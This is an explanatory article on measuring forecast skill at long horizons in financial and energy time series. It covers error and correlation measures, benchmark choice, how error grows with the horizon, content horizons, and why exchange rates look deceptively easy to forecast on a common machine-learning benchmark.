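# Forecast skill at long horizons in financial and energy series

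## What horizon, error, correlation and skill mean

A time series is a record of one quantity at regular intervals, such as the daily close of a stock index or the hourly electricity use of a country. Forecast skill is how much a forecast of such a series improves on a simple rule that needs no model. Much of the vocabulary comes from meteorology, but economists, hydrologists and machine-learning researchers use the same measures, sometimes under other names.

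Forecasts become less accurate further into the future, but at very different rates. Electricity use follows the time of day, the calendar and the weather, so a good forecast of it stays accurate for weeks. An exchange rate or a share index has no such regular pattern, so it is hard to beat a forecast that the value will stay the same as today. Comparing the two kinds of series requires measures that work on both, and the usual measures can give very different results for the same forecast.

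### Horizon and error

Suppose that the electricity company of a small town forecasts the next day's use every evening. Five days of forecasts and outcomes, in megawatt-hours (MWh), might look like this:

| Day | Outcome | Forecast | Error | Squared error | Use on the day before | Use on the same day last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 110 | 120 | +10 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Saturday | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 110 | 80 |
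| Sunday | 70 | 80 | +10 | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Monday | 100 | 110 | +10 | 100 | 70 | 110 |
| Tuesday | 130 | 120 | −10 | 100 | 100 | 120 |

The last two columns hold what a forecaster without any model could have used instead.

The forecast horizon, h, is the number of time steps between when a forecast is made and the time it is about. Here h is one day throughout; a forecast for Tuesday made on the previous Friday would have a horizon of four days. When the target is an average over a period, there is no single target date to count to. The World Meteorological Organization's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, a set of rules for checking seasonal outlooks, defines lead time as the time from the issue of the forecast to the start of the period. A three-month outlook issued one month before the period starts has a lead of one month, although its last day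 is four months away.

The error is the forecast minus the outcome. The mean error, or bias, of the five forecasts is +4 MWh, so the company forecasts somewhat too high on average. The bias doesn't measure the size of the misses, because positive and negative errors cancel. The mean squared error (MSE) avoids this by averaging the squared errors, which gives 400 divided by 5, or 80. Its square root, the RMSE, is 8.9 MWh, in the same unit as the forecasts. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so one miss of 20 MWh adds as much to the MSE as four misses of 10 MWh.

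Two other common measures are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). The MAE averages the misses without their signs and is 8 MWh here. The MAPE first divides each miss by the outcome, which gives 8.2%, and is undefined when an outcome is zero. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, point out that forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes minimises the MSE, while forecasting the median minimises the MAE, so a forecast tuned for one measure will usually score worse on the other.

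Whether 8.9 MWh is a lot depends on how much the town's use varies. The outcomes average 100 MWh and have a standard deviation (the typical distance from their average) of 20 MWh. Dividing the RMSE by that standard deviation gives a relative error of 0.45, which can be compared between a town and a country, or between electricity and shares.

### Correlation and R-squared

Correlation, r, measures how closely forecasts and outcomes move together, from −1 to 1. Each day's forecast minus the average forecast is multiplied by that day's outcome minus the average outcome, and r is the average of these products divided by both standard deviations. Here the forecasts average 104 with a standard deviation of 16.2, the products average 300, and r is 0.92.

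Correlation does not detect errors of level or scale, because the calculation subtracts both averages and divides by both spreads. Adding 40 MWh to every forecast in the table leaves the correlation at 0.92 but raises the RMSE from 8.9 to 44.7 MWh. Suppose instead that the bias is removed and each forecast's distance from the average is tripled, so that the company forecasts 28 MWh for Sunday and 148 MWh for Tuesday. The correlation is still 0.92, but the RMSE is 31 MWh. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of meteorologists, gives the same warning alongside ten temperature forecasts that correlate with the outcomes at 0.914, although one of them was 6 °C off. The meteorologist Allan Murphy concluded in *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance* (1995) that correlation and its square are not by themselves an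 adequate basis for firm conclusions about a forecast.

R-squared is the share of the outcome's variance that a forecast accounts for. It can be computed by squaring the correlation, which gives 0.85 for the town, or by taking one minus the ratio of the MSE to the variance of the outcomes, which gives 1 − 80/400, or 0.80. The two agree for an ordinary linear regression judged on the same data that fitted it, but they can differ out-of-sample, on data not used to fit the model. Only the second can be negative. For the forecasts with 40 MWh added, it is −4.0, while the squared correlation is 0.85 and doesn't reflect the errors that a user of those forecasts would have faced. Hydrologists call the second version the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. *Kling-Gupta linear regression* (2026) interprets a value of 1 as a perfect forecast, 0 as one no better than the average, and a negative value as one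 worse than the average.

### Skill against three benchmarks

Skill is the share by which a forecast reduces the error of a named simple benchmark:

skill = 1 − (MSE of the forecast) / (MSE of the benchmark)

Three benchmarks cover most uses. The long-run average is the same number every day, say 100 for the town. The no-change forecast, also called persistence, naive or random-walk, repeats the latest value. The seasonal-naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, which for the town is the same day last week.

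| Benchmark | MSE of the benchmark | Skill of the company's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 400 | 0.80 |
| No change | 540 | 0.85 |
| Seasonal-naive | 80 | 0.00 |

The company's forecast has low error and high correlation but no skill, because it captures only the weekly pattern, which anyone could reproduce by repeating last week's figures.

The hardest benchmark to beat depends on the series. According to *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, the average is the best possible forecast for a series that scatters at random around a fixed level. A no-change forecast is best for a random walk, where each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable shock. A seasonal-naive forecast is best when each value equals the one a cycle earlier plus noise. The chapter also cites a survey of several businesses in which half of the forecasts were no better than a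 no-change forecast.

A skill figure therefore means little without its benchmark, and it also depends on the error measure. The town's skill of 0.80 against the average is based on MSE. With RMSE, the same forecasts have a skill of 1 − 8.9/20, or 0.55. Swapping the forecast and the benchmark also changes more than the sign of the skill. Under MSE, the company's skill of 0.80 against the average corresponds to a skill of −4 for the average against the company. *fev-bench* (2025), which presents a collection of 100 forecasting tasks, gives the same caution about its pairwise scores. The collection's headline figure uses seasonal-naive as the benchmark and a geometric mean of error ratios across tasks. On that scale, *t0* (2026), which presents a general-purpose forecasting model, reports a skill of 42.2%, meaning the model's typical error is a little over half that of seasonal-naive.

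### Murphy's decomposition

In 1988 Murphy showed how skill against the average depends on correlation. Write S for the standard deviation of the outcomes, s for that of the forecasts, and B for the bias. In the form that *Comparison of indicators to evaluate the performance of climate models* (2023) uses, with the average of the observed outcomes as the benchmark, the formula is:

skill = r² − (r − s/S)² − (B/S)²

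The squared correlation is the highest skill the forecast could achieve. The formula subtracts one penalty from it for forecasts that vary too much or too little, and another for bias. For the town this gives 0.852 − 0.012 − 0.040 = 0.800, the figure in the table. The company's forecasts lose more skill by being 4 MWh too high on average than by varying slightly too little.

*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) describes an earlier, closely related formula from economics, in which Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) split the squared error itself into a mean, a slope and a residual component. The town's MSE of 80 consists of 16.0 for bias (the mean component), 4.9 for wrong scale (the slope component) and a residual of 59.1. Somebody who knew the right straight-line correction (multiply each forecast by 1.14 and subtract 18.2) could remove the first two components and lower the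 RMSE from 8.9 to 7.7 MWh, but no such correction can reduce the residual.

Now take a forecast that needs no correction. Its bias is zero, and its scale is right when s/S equals r, so both penalties vanish and skill equals r². The MSE is then (1 − r²) times the variance of the outcomes, and taking square roots gives

RMSE / S = √(1 − r²)

Mayer and Yang base their proposed skill score on this relation. For such a forecast, error and correlation measure the same quantity, so if one gets worse at a longer horizon, the other must too.

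| Correlation r | Skill against the average (r²) | Relative error √(1 − r²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The relation between correlation and error is strongly nonlinear. A drop in correlation from 0.99 to 0.95 more than doubles the error, while a drop from 0.50 to 0.20 increases it by only 13%. At r = 0.50, which many fields would regard as respectable, a forecaster's error is just 13% lower than that of someone who always forecasts the average.

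Properly scaled forecasts vary less than the outcomes, and the weaker the correlation, the less they should vary. If forecasts vary as much as the outcomes, s/S = 1 and the formula becomes 2r − 1, which is positive only when r exceeds 0.5. The WMO rules mention the same threshold. No-change forecasts of a stationary series (one whose average, spread and dependence on its own past stay the same over time) also have s/S = 1, because earlier values vary as much as later ones. They therefore beat the average only when the correlation between the series and its own values h steps earlier exceeds 0.5. In the town's five days that correlation is 0.23, and the average has the lower MSE, 400 against 540.

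With the best weights, a mix of the two benchmarks is at least as good as either alone. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* noted that meteorologists had known this for some thirty years but had made little use of it. The relative error of the mix is √(1 − g²), where g is the correlation of the series with its own value h steps earlier. For a series with g = 0.80, a well-scaled forecast with r = 0.90 has an RMSE skill of 56% against the average and 27% against the mix.

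Mayer and Yang tried the mixed benchmark on 32,400 sets of day-ahead solar power forecasts, each covering a year. The set with the lowest RMSE had a skill of 36.1%, and the set with the lowest MAE had one of 33.7%. After a linear correction, they would have skills of 36.4% and 36.1%, so almost all of the gap came from scale and bias. Mayer and Yang add that this "potential" skill also makes heavily biased forecasts look better than they are, and a user who does not make the correction gets the raw error.

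### Levels and changes

A forecast of tomorrow's index level and a forecast of tomorrow's change can have the same errors in points, because the level is today's known value plus the change. But correlation and R-squared depend on how large those errors are relative to the spread of the values being forecast, which reflects years of drift for the level and only single-day movements for the change. A forecast that repeats today's level can therefore score close to 1 on levels while containing no information about the change.

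*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) tests forecasts of the next day's close of the S&P 500, the main index of large US shares. Over 966 trading days, the no-change forecast had a correlation of 0.9973 and an RMSE of 53.16 points. The paper's regressions and neural networks all reached correlations of about 0.997 too, but none had an average RMSE below 53.16. The best neural network averaged 53.97, a skill of about −0.03 against no change. By the relation above, a correlation of 0.9973 means a relative error of 0.07, so the index levels must have had a standard deviation of roughly 720 points. An error of 53 points is small relative to that spread, even though it is the typical size of one day's change, all of which the no-change forecast misses. Correlation makes forecasts of exchange-rate levels look equally good.

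In *Deep Learning Forecasting of the U.S. Aggregate Bond Index*, Verma, General and Ndzonde Fonkou (2026) found the same difference between forecasting levels and forecasting returns. Their neural network forecast the index's next-day level with an R-squared of about 0.987, but a forecast of no change also scored about 0.987. When they trained the network on daily returns (approximately percentage changes), its R-squared was −0.0004.

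In Verma and colleagues' results, the network's MAE on returns was 30% below that of the no-change benchmark, which forecasts that today's return will equal yesterday's. This benchmark is weak when returns are close to independent from day to day. Its error contains yesterday's shock as well as today's, so it should be about √2, or 1.41, times the error of a constant forecast of zero. The benchmark's MAE was 1.42 times the network's. The network had learned to forecast almost exactly zero, and the whole 30% came from the weakness of the benchmark.

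## Why forecast error grows with the horizon

Suppose a town's electricity company forecasts Friday's demand on Monday and again on Thursday. On Thursday it knows everything it knew on Monday, plus three more days of readings and a newer weather forecast. If none of that is useful, the company can repeat Monday's figure, so the expected error of its best forecast is no larger on Thursday than on Monday.

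### Earlier forecasts rest on less information

Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, give a formal version of this argument. Under squared error, the best forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes given the information set, which is all the information available to the forecaster. Monday's information set is a subset of Thursday's. For a fixed target date, the MSE of the best forecast therefore cannot fall as the horizon lengthens, and it rises whenever useful information arrives between the earlier forecast and the later one.

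Correlation falls for the same reason. The best forecast has no bias and the right scale, so a higher MSE means a lower correlation. As the horizon grows, the forecasts must also vary less and move closer to the long-run average. Professional forecasts of US inflation show this pattern. In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) plot forecasts from a 2016 survey. At the longer horizons, the forecasts settle at about 2.3%, close to inflation's 2.27% average over the study period.

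The argument concerns expected errors, so Monday's forecast for a particular Friday can still turn out more accurate than a later one. It also assumes that the forecaster forgets nothing, interprets the available information correctly and wants to minimise squared error. Real forecasters don't always meet these conditions. Patton and Timmermann tested the US Federal Reserve's internal forecasts for 1981 to 2000, made up to five quarters ahead, and rejected optimality for GDP growth and both inflation measures they examined. For one of the inflation measures, the forecasts varied more at longer horizons, when they should have varied less.

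Goodwin and Tian (2017), in *A State Space Approach to Evaluate Multi-horizon Forecasts*, split forecast errors into bias, noise unrelated to the outcome, and the effect of events after the forecast date. Only the effect of later events has to grow with the horizon. In forecasts of Melbourne's daily maximum temperature up to 14 days ahead, they found that both noise and later events contributed to the error. New information became the main reason for revising a forecast only in the last seven days before the target date, and the largest amount arrived six days before it.

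### When longer forecasts look better

Published error figures sometimes fall as the horizon grows, even when the forecasts are sound. This is usually because the period being forecast changes along with the horizon. Patton and Timmermann's example is the Great Moderation, a marked calming of the US economy around 1984. If the standard deviation of the shocks halves, the MSE of a forecast that can only give the average falls to a quarter. A forecast made in 1982 for growth in 1985 could then have a smaller expected error than one made on the same day for 1983. But a forecast for 1985 made in 1984 would still be at least as good as one made in 1982.

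Forecast error for electricity use can fall as the horizon grows, because some hours are harder to predict than others. If early evening use is much harder to predict than use in the middle of the night, a forecast made at midnight for 3 a.m. on the second night, 27 hours ahead, will usually have a smaller error than one for 6 p.m., 18 hours ahead. Over a 48-hour forecast, a plot of error against horizon will then rise and fall with the time of day. Comparing forecasts of the same hour made at different times removes this effect. Patton and Timmermann show that the ordering of errors by horizon also holds for averages over many dates with different variances, as long as every horizon covers the same dates.

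Error can also fall with the horizon when the forecaster uses only part of the series' history. Patton and Timmermann describe a series in which each value equals 0.1 times the previous value, plus 0.8 times the value before that, plus a shock. Each value has a correlation of 0.50 with the previous value and 0.85 with the value before that. A forecaster who uses only the latest value, with the best weight for each horizon, has an MSE of 75% of the series' variance at one step and 28% at two. A forecaster who uses the two latest values has an MSE of 27.0% at one step and 27.3% at two, so error rises with the horizon again.

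The same effect is larger in seasonal series. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, works through a monthly series that depends on both the previous month and the same month a year earlier. Catt measures predictability by mutual information, which captures any kind of dependence, but the results for this series can be converted to correlations. When the forecast uses only the latest value, the best achievable correlation with the outcome is about 0.5 at one month, 0.03 at six months and 0.8 at twelve. When it uses the latest thirteen values, the correlation is 0.85 at one month and 0.80 at both six and twelve. The series is therefore still predictable at six months, but the forecast needs last year's values.

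### Error as a sum of shocks

To find how fast error grows, it helps to write a series as the sum of the shocks that have hit it:

outcome at time t = average + ε(t) + ψ₁ε(t−1) + ψ₂ε(t−2) + …

Each ε is a shock, an unpredictable movement with mean zero and variance σ², uncorrelated with the other shocks. The weight ψⱼ is the part of a shock that remains after j steps. A new shock counts in full, so ψ₀ is 1.

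A forecaster who stands h steps before the target date can work out all the shocks so far but none of the next h. The best guess for each of those is zero, so the forecast error consists entirely of them. Because the shocks are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

MSE(h) = σ² × (1 + ψ₁² + ψ₂² + … + ψ²₍ₕ₋₁₎)

Each extra step adds a square, which cannot be negative. If the weights die away quickly enough, the sum levels off at the variance of the series itself, and the forecaster can do no better than the average. If they don't die away, the error grows without limit. (In weather the shocks need not come from outside, since tiny errors in measuring the present state of the atmosphere grow by themselves.)

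### Three model series

Three simple series show how much the weights matter. In a first-order autoregression, each value's distance from the average is a fixed fraction of the previous distance, plus a shock. With a coefficient of 0.95, the weights are 1, 0.95, 0.95² and so on. The best forecast multiplies the latest distance from the average by 0.95 to the power h. Its correlation with the outcome is also 0.95 to the power h, which gives 0.60 at 10 steps and 0.21 at 30. The MSE is

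MSE(h) = σ² × (1 − 0.95²ʰ) / (1 − 0.95²)

and levels off at 10.3σ², the variance of the series. The RMSE therefore approaches 3.20σ.

In a random walk, the coefficient is 1 and every shock stays in the series permanently. All the weights are 1, so the MSE is hσ² and the RMSE is σ√h. If the typical daily shock to a share price is 1%, the typical error of a no-change forecast is about 4.6% after a month of 21 trading days and 16% after a year of 252. Share prices and exchange rates roughly follow this pattern, because traders tend to act on predictable changes before they happen.

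The last series repeats a fixed cycle and adds fresh noise at each step. A forecaster who knows the cycle misses only the noise at the target date, so the MSE is σ² at every horizon. If the cycle has a standard deviation of 3σ, the correlation between forecast and outcome is also the same at every horizon, at 3/√10, or about 0.95.

| Steps ahead | Autoregression: correlation | Autoregression: RMSE | Random walk: RMSE | Cycle plus noise: correlation | Cycle plus noise: RMSE |
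|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ | 0.95 | 1.00σ |
| 5 | 0.77 | 2.03σ | 2.24σ | 0.95 | 1.00σ |
| 10 | 0.60 | 2.57σ | 3.16σ | 0.95 | 1.00σ |
| 20 | 0.36 | 2.99σ | 4.47σ | 0.95 | 1.00σ |
| 30 | 0.21 | 3.13σ | 5.48σ | 0.95 | 1.00σ |
| 60 | 0.05 | 3.20σ | 7.75σ | 0.95 | 1.00σ |

The table gives no correlation for the random walk because the walk's level has no fixed spread to compare the error with, and the best forecast of its change is always zero.

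All three series have the same error at one step, so one-step accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy at 30 steps. Small differences in the coefficient also have large effects at long horizons. With a coefficient of 0.99, the correlation at 30 steps is 0.74 instead of 0.21, and the RMSE is 4.77σ, much closer to the random walk's 5.48σ. With a coefficient of 0.3, a forecast accounts for 9% of the variance at one step and less than 1% at two.

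The best simple benchmark can change as the horizon grows. A no-change forecast beats the average when the correlation between the current value and the one being forecast is above 0.5. In the autoregression with a coefficient of 0.95, this holds up to 13 steps ahead. Beyond that the average is better, and at very long horizons the RMSE of the no-change forecast is √2 times that of the average.

Real cycles change slightly over time, so their error curves rise slowly with the horizon. Suppose that a cycle lasts a week and that each point in it shifts at random by about 0.1σ from one week to the next. These shifts accumulate like the steps of a random walk. After a year, the RMSE would be 1.23σ, compared with 1.00σ if the cycle were fixed.

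### Estimation error

So far the forecaster has known the exact rule behind the series. A real forecaster has to estimate it from past data, and the resulting error also depends on the horizon. In the same autoregression, if the average is known but the estimated coefficient is off by a small amount d, the h-th power of that estimate is off by about h × 0.95^(h−1) × d. The resulting error in the forecast is that amount times the latest value's distance from the average.

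With T past observations, the average value of d² is about (1 − 0.95²)/T. The latest distance from the average has a variance of σ²/(1 − 0.95²). Multiplying the pieces together cancels the factor 1 − 0.95² and leaves

extra MSE ≈ h² × 0.95^(2(h−1)) × σ² / T

The h² appears because a small error in the coefficient compounds at every step. The power of 0.95 shrinks the effect of that error at long horizons, because a distant forecast is close to the average whatever the exact coefficient. With 100 observations, the extra MSE rises from 0.01σ² at one step to 0.40σ² at 10, peaks at 0.57σ² around 20, and falls to 0.46σ² at 30. It is never more than 7% of the MSE from future shocks.

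Not knowing the true average of a series adds more error to forecasts at long horizons. Neighbouring values of this series are so similar that 100 observations estimate the average only about as well as three independent ones would. The sample average typically differs from the true one by about 1.8σ, and nearly all of that error carries over into distant forecasts.

For a random walk with a steady drift, the forecaster estimates the drift as the average of T past changes and multiplies it by the horizon h. Error in this estimate adds h²σ²/T to the forecast error variance, on top of the hσ² from future shocks. With ten years of monthly data, the added variance is 10% of the shock variance at 12 months and 50% at 60 months. For the repeating cycle, averaging each point over n past cycles adds only σ²/n at every horizon.

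### Structural breaks

All these formulas assume that the future follows the same rule as the past. A structural break is a lasting change in the rule, for example after a new tax, a war or a change in central bank policy. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry argue that shifts in the average level or growth rate of economic series cause most serious forecast failures.

The chance of a break before the target date rises with the horizon. If a break has a 1% chance of occurring in any month, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹², or 11%, within 12 months and 45% within 60. If each break is equally likely to move the average of the cycle-plus-noise series up or down by 2σ, each additional month of horizon adds 0.04σ² to the expected MSE. The forecast's RMSE, which was 1.00σ at every horizon without breaks, rises to 1.22σ at 12 months and 1.84σ at 60. The series now behaves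 partly like a random walk, although most forecasters would see no break in their first few years of data.

A break that has already happened can also make forecasts worse if the forecaster hasn't noticed it. If the average of the autoregression has risen by 10 units and the forecaster still uses the old one, the forecasts will be too low by 0.5 units at one step, 4 units at 10 steps and nearly 8 at 30, because the average gets more weight as the horizon grows. The break would be hard to detect from one-step errors. A no-change forecast doesn't have this bias because it starts from the latest value, which already reflects the new average. This is one reason why simple benchmarks often do well in economics.

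### Recursive and direct forecasts

A forecaster can predict a value twelve months ahead in two ways. A recursive (or iterated) forecast uses a model that predicts one month ahead, feeding each prediction back in as if it were data until it reaches the twelfth month. A direct forecast uses a separate model that predicts the value twelve months ahead from today's data.

Recursive forecasts use the data more efficiently if the one-step model is right. For the autoregression with 100 observations, a standard large-sample formula implies that estimation error adds 0.55σ² to the direct method's MSE at 10 steps and 1.63σ² at 30, compared with 0.40σ² and 0.46σ² for the recursive method. But repeating a wrong one-step model can compound its mistakes. In Patton and Timmermann's series with weights of 0.1 and 0.8, a recursive forecast from the latest value alone has a two-step MSE of 64% of the variance,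 compared with 28% for a direct forecast from the same value.

Theorists had tended to favour direct forecasts because simple models are rarely exactly right. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested this on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. They re-estimated each model every month, using only data up to that month, and for most series started forecasting in 1979. The table gives the average MSE of the direct forecasts divided by that of the recursive ones, so a figure above 1 means the recursive forecasts had the lower error.

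| Series | Past months in the model | 3 months ahead | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money (35 series) | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money (35 series) | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All others (135 series) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| All others (135 series) | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

For most series, the recursive method did better than the direct method, and its advantage grew with the horizon, as one would expect if estimation error mattered more than a wrong model. The direct method did better for prices, wages and money. The best forecasts of these series seem to draw on many past months, so a model that uses only four has errors that recursion makes worse. Letting the recursive model use twelve past months removed nearly all of the direct method's advantage.

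Results for individual series varied widely around the averages. At 24 months, the direct method's MSE was more than 20% higher for about a tenth of the series, even with four past months in the model, and at least 15% lower for another tenth. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, similarly found from theory and simulations that recursive forecasts do better when samples are small or horizons long, and that direct forecasts can do better when the model leaves out part of how the series depends on its past.

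### Content horizons

With a known coefficient, a forecast from the autoregression always keeps some advantage over the average, even if it becomes tiny. When the coefficient has to be estimated, there is a point beyond which estimation error adds more to the forecast error than the remaining predictability removes, so the forecast no longer improves on the average. The economist John Galbraith called this point the content horizon. *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series* defines a forecast's content as its skill against the average.

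For the autoregression with a known average, the remaining advantage is 0.95²ʰσ²/(1 − 0.95²). Setting it equal to the estimation cost gives

content horizon ≈ 0.95 × √(T / (1 − 0.95²))

With 100 observations this is about 30 steps, and with 400 it is about 61. Direct forecasts have larger estimation error, which cuts the figure for 100 observations to about 20 steps. These numbers are rough because the approximation for the recursive method works best when h is small, but they show that the horizon depends on the method and the amount of data as well as on the series.

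Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, estimated content horizons for Canadian and US economic series from 1969 to early 2004. They tried autoregressions, models that condense as many as 229 other series into a few common factors, and combinations of the two. The table gives the longest horizon at which the best method's MSE was still at least 5% lower than that of the average. A plus sign means this was the longest horizon they tried.

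| Series | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of real GDP | 1 quarter | 1 quarter |
| Growth of industrial production | not tested | 1 month |
| Growth of real disposable income | 16+ quarters | 0 months |
| Government balance as a share of GDP | 7 quarters | 16+ quarters |
| Trade balance as a share of GDP | 16+ quarters | 16+ quarters |
| Three-month real interest rate | 36+ months | 28 months |
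| Inflation over twelve months | 36+ months | 36+ months |

The short horizons for GDP and industrial production are more trustworthy than the long ones. Where much content remained at the longest horizon, its standard error was about 0.15 to 0.20. Galbraith and Tkacz also warn that a shift in a series' average can make it look more persistent than it is, and they suspect this happened with inflation. Raising the threshold from a 5% reduction to 10% cuts the horizon for the US real interest rate from 28 months to 4. For Canadian income, the formula for a pure autoregression gives a horizon of 3 quarters, compared with 16 or more in the table.

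Forecasters often go well beyond these limits. Galbraith and Tkacz surveyed about eighty published studies and noted the longest horizon in each. For US GDP, the median was eight quarters and the maximum was forty. Forecasting that far ahead can be reasonable, since a government or company may need a figure for a distant year, but a user would want to know that the figure is little more than an average.

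Breitung and Knüppel turned the idea into two formal statistical tests. One compares the forecasts' MSE with the variance of the outcomes, and the other checks whether forecasts and outcomes are positively correlated. They applied the tests to professional forecasts for seven large economies and the euro area, made up to six quarters ahead between 1996 and 2016. For quarterly GDP growth, the median content horizon was 1.5 quarters by the MSE test and 2 by the correlation test, close to the earlier estimates. For inflation over the past year, it was 3 quarters by both tests, partly because a year's inflation includes months that the forecaster already knows.

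How far ahead forecasters can predict depends on the information they have. In Japan, the government announced changes in sales tax well in advance, so forecasters could predict their effect on prices. When Breitung and Knüppel included the periods around these changes, the content horizon for inflation rose from 3 or 4 quarters to at least 6.

The tests tend to underestimate the horizon when predictability is weak. Breitung and Knüppel simulated an autoregression in which some predictability remains at every horizon, but the estimated horizon was four steps or more in only 1% to 3% of the samples. A short estimated horizon may therefore mean that the remaining skill is too small to detect with 50 or 100 forecasts.

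Content horizons also depend on which average serves as the benchmark. Galbraith and Tkacz point out that a weather forecaster predicting the temperature for a date a year away would normally give the historical average for that date. This forecast has no content if the benchmark is that same average, but it has a great deal if the benchmark is the average for the whole year, and would have just as much ten years ahead if the climate stayed the same.

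## Exchange rates and electricity use on the same machine-learning benchmark

Machine-learning researchers usually compare forecasting methods on a small set of public datasets that includes exchange rates and electricity use. In *Modeling Long- and Short-Term Temporal Patterns with Deep Neural Networks*, Lai, Chang and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network called LSTNet on these two datasets and on solar power and road traffic data. They also published all four datasets.

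| Dataset | Series | One step | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 8 currencies | 1 day | 7,588 steps |
| Electricity | 321 customers | 1 hour | 26,304 steps (three years) |
| Solar power | 137 plants in Alabama | 10 minutes | 52,560 steps (one year) |
| Traffic | 862 road sensors around San Francisco | 1 hour | 17,544 steps (two years) |

Lai and colleagues date the exchange rates from 1990 to 2016, but the series has 7,588 daily values, which is more than the number of weekdays in that period and less than the total number of days. *FinTSBridge* (2025), which tests forecasting models on financial data, gives October 2010 as the end of the same series. A series of 7,588 consecutive calendar days starting at the beginning of 1990 would end in that month.

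LSTNet adds together two forecasts. One comes from a neural network that looks for patterns in the recent past and, in the version called LSTNet-Skip, has direct links to the same hour on earlier days. The other comes from a plain autoregression, a weighted sum of the latest values. Lai and colleagues trained a separate model for each horizon on the first 60% of the data, chose its settings on the next 20% and tested it on the last 20%. LSTNet-Skip had these results:

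| Steps ahead | Solar: relative error | Solar: correlation | Electricity: relative error | Electricity: correlation | Exchange rates: relative error | Exchange rates: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.184 | 0.984 | 0.086 | 0.928 | 0.023 | 0.974 |
| 6 | 0.256 | 0.969 | 0.093 | 0.914 | 0.028 | 0.966 |
| 12 | 0.325 | 0.947 | 0.101 | 0.908 | 0.036 | 0.951 |
| 24 | 0.464 | 0.887 | 0.101 | 0.912 | 0.045 | 0.935 |

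A 24-step forecast covers four hours for solar power, one day for electricity and 24 days for exchange rates. Exchange-rate forecasts still have a lower error and a higher correlation than electricity forecasts at every horizon, so exchange rates look easier to forecast.

The good scores for exchange rates come mostly from the way the two measures work, and the network itself contributed nothing to them. A plain autoregression's relative error on exchange rates was within 1% of LSTNet-Skip's at all four horizons and lower at three. But on solar power 24 steps ahead, the network's error was 47% below the autoregression's. Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of repeating patterns in exchange rates.

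### One average for series of different size

Lai and colleagues calculate the relative error as the RMSE over all series divided by the spread of all values around a single overall average. That spread includes the differences between series, which a forecaster knows from the start. The pound was worth roughly 1.50 US dollars in these years and the yen about one cent, so the differences between currencies are much larger than the movements of any one currency.

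Suppose one currency averages 1.50 dollars and another 0.50. Both have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the forecasts of both have an RMSE of 0.015. Each currency then has a relative error of 0.30 when its RMSE is divided by its own standard deviation. But when the two are pooled, the standard deviation around their common average of 1.00 is about 0.50, so the relative error is only 0.03.

The correlations don't have this problem, because Lai and colleagues calculate one for each series and then average them. For an unbiased, properly scaled forecast, the relative error should be √(1 − r²), which gives a rough check on the published figures:

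| Series | Published relative error, 3 to 24 steps | Relative error implied by the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 0.18 to 0.46 | 0.18 to 0.46 |
| Traffic | 0.48 to 0.50 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| Electricity | 0.09 to 0.10 | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Exchange rates | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.23 to 0.35 |

For solar power, the published and implied figures agree, which suggests that the plants' average outputs differ little compared with the swing between night and midday. For electricity, the published figure is about a quarter of the implied one because some customers use far more than others. For exchange rates, the published figure is only about a tenth of the implied one.

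### Why a no-change forecast correlates so well

After the correction for pooling, exchange-rate forecasts still have a lower relative error than electricity forecasts. The remaining advantage comes from the high correlations, which a no-change forecast of a random walk would also have.

For a random walk, the no-change forecast's errors at h days have a variance of hσ², where σ² is again the variance of one day's shock. Over a test window much longer than h, the forecasts and the outcomes are mostly the same values shifted by h days, so they have about the same variance, V. The difference between two series with equal variances has a variance of 2V(1 − r), which gives

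r ≈ 1 − hσ² / (2V)

To find V, note that the variance of a set of values is half the average squared difference between two of them picked at random. Two random days in a window of T days are T/3 days apart on average, so their values have an expected squared difference of σ²T/3, and V is about σ²T/6. Substituting this gives

r ≈ 1 − 3h/T

The size of the shocks cancels out, so the correlation should be about the same for calm and volatile currencies. Only the forecast horizon and the length of the test matter. For one-day forecasts over 966 days, the approximation gives a correlation of 0.9969, close to the 0.9973 for Sitaula and Opitz's no-change forecast of the S&P 500. A 24-day forecast would have a correlation of about 0.95 in a test of 1,518 days, the last fifth of the exchange-rate data, but only about 0.71 in a test of 250 days.

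The approximation uses the average variance of a random walk, but individual walks vary widely. The same errors lower the correlation much more when a walk stays close to where it started. Averaged over many random walks, the correlation is closer to 1 − 5.4h/T.

| Days ahead | 1 − 3h/T | 1 − 5.4h/T | Plain autoregression | LSTNet-Skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.973 | 0.974 |
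| 6 | 0.988 | 0.979 | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| 12 | 0.976 | 0.957 | 0.953 | 0.951 |
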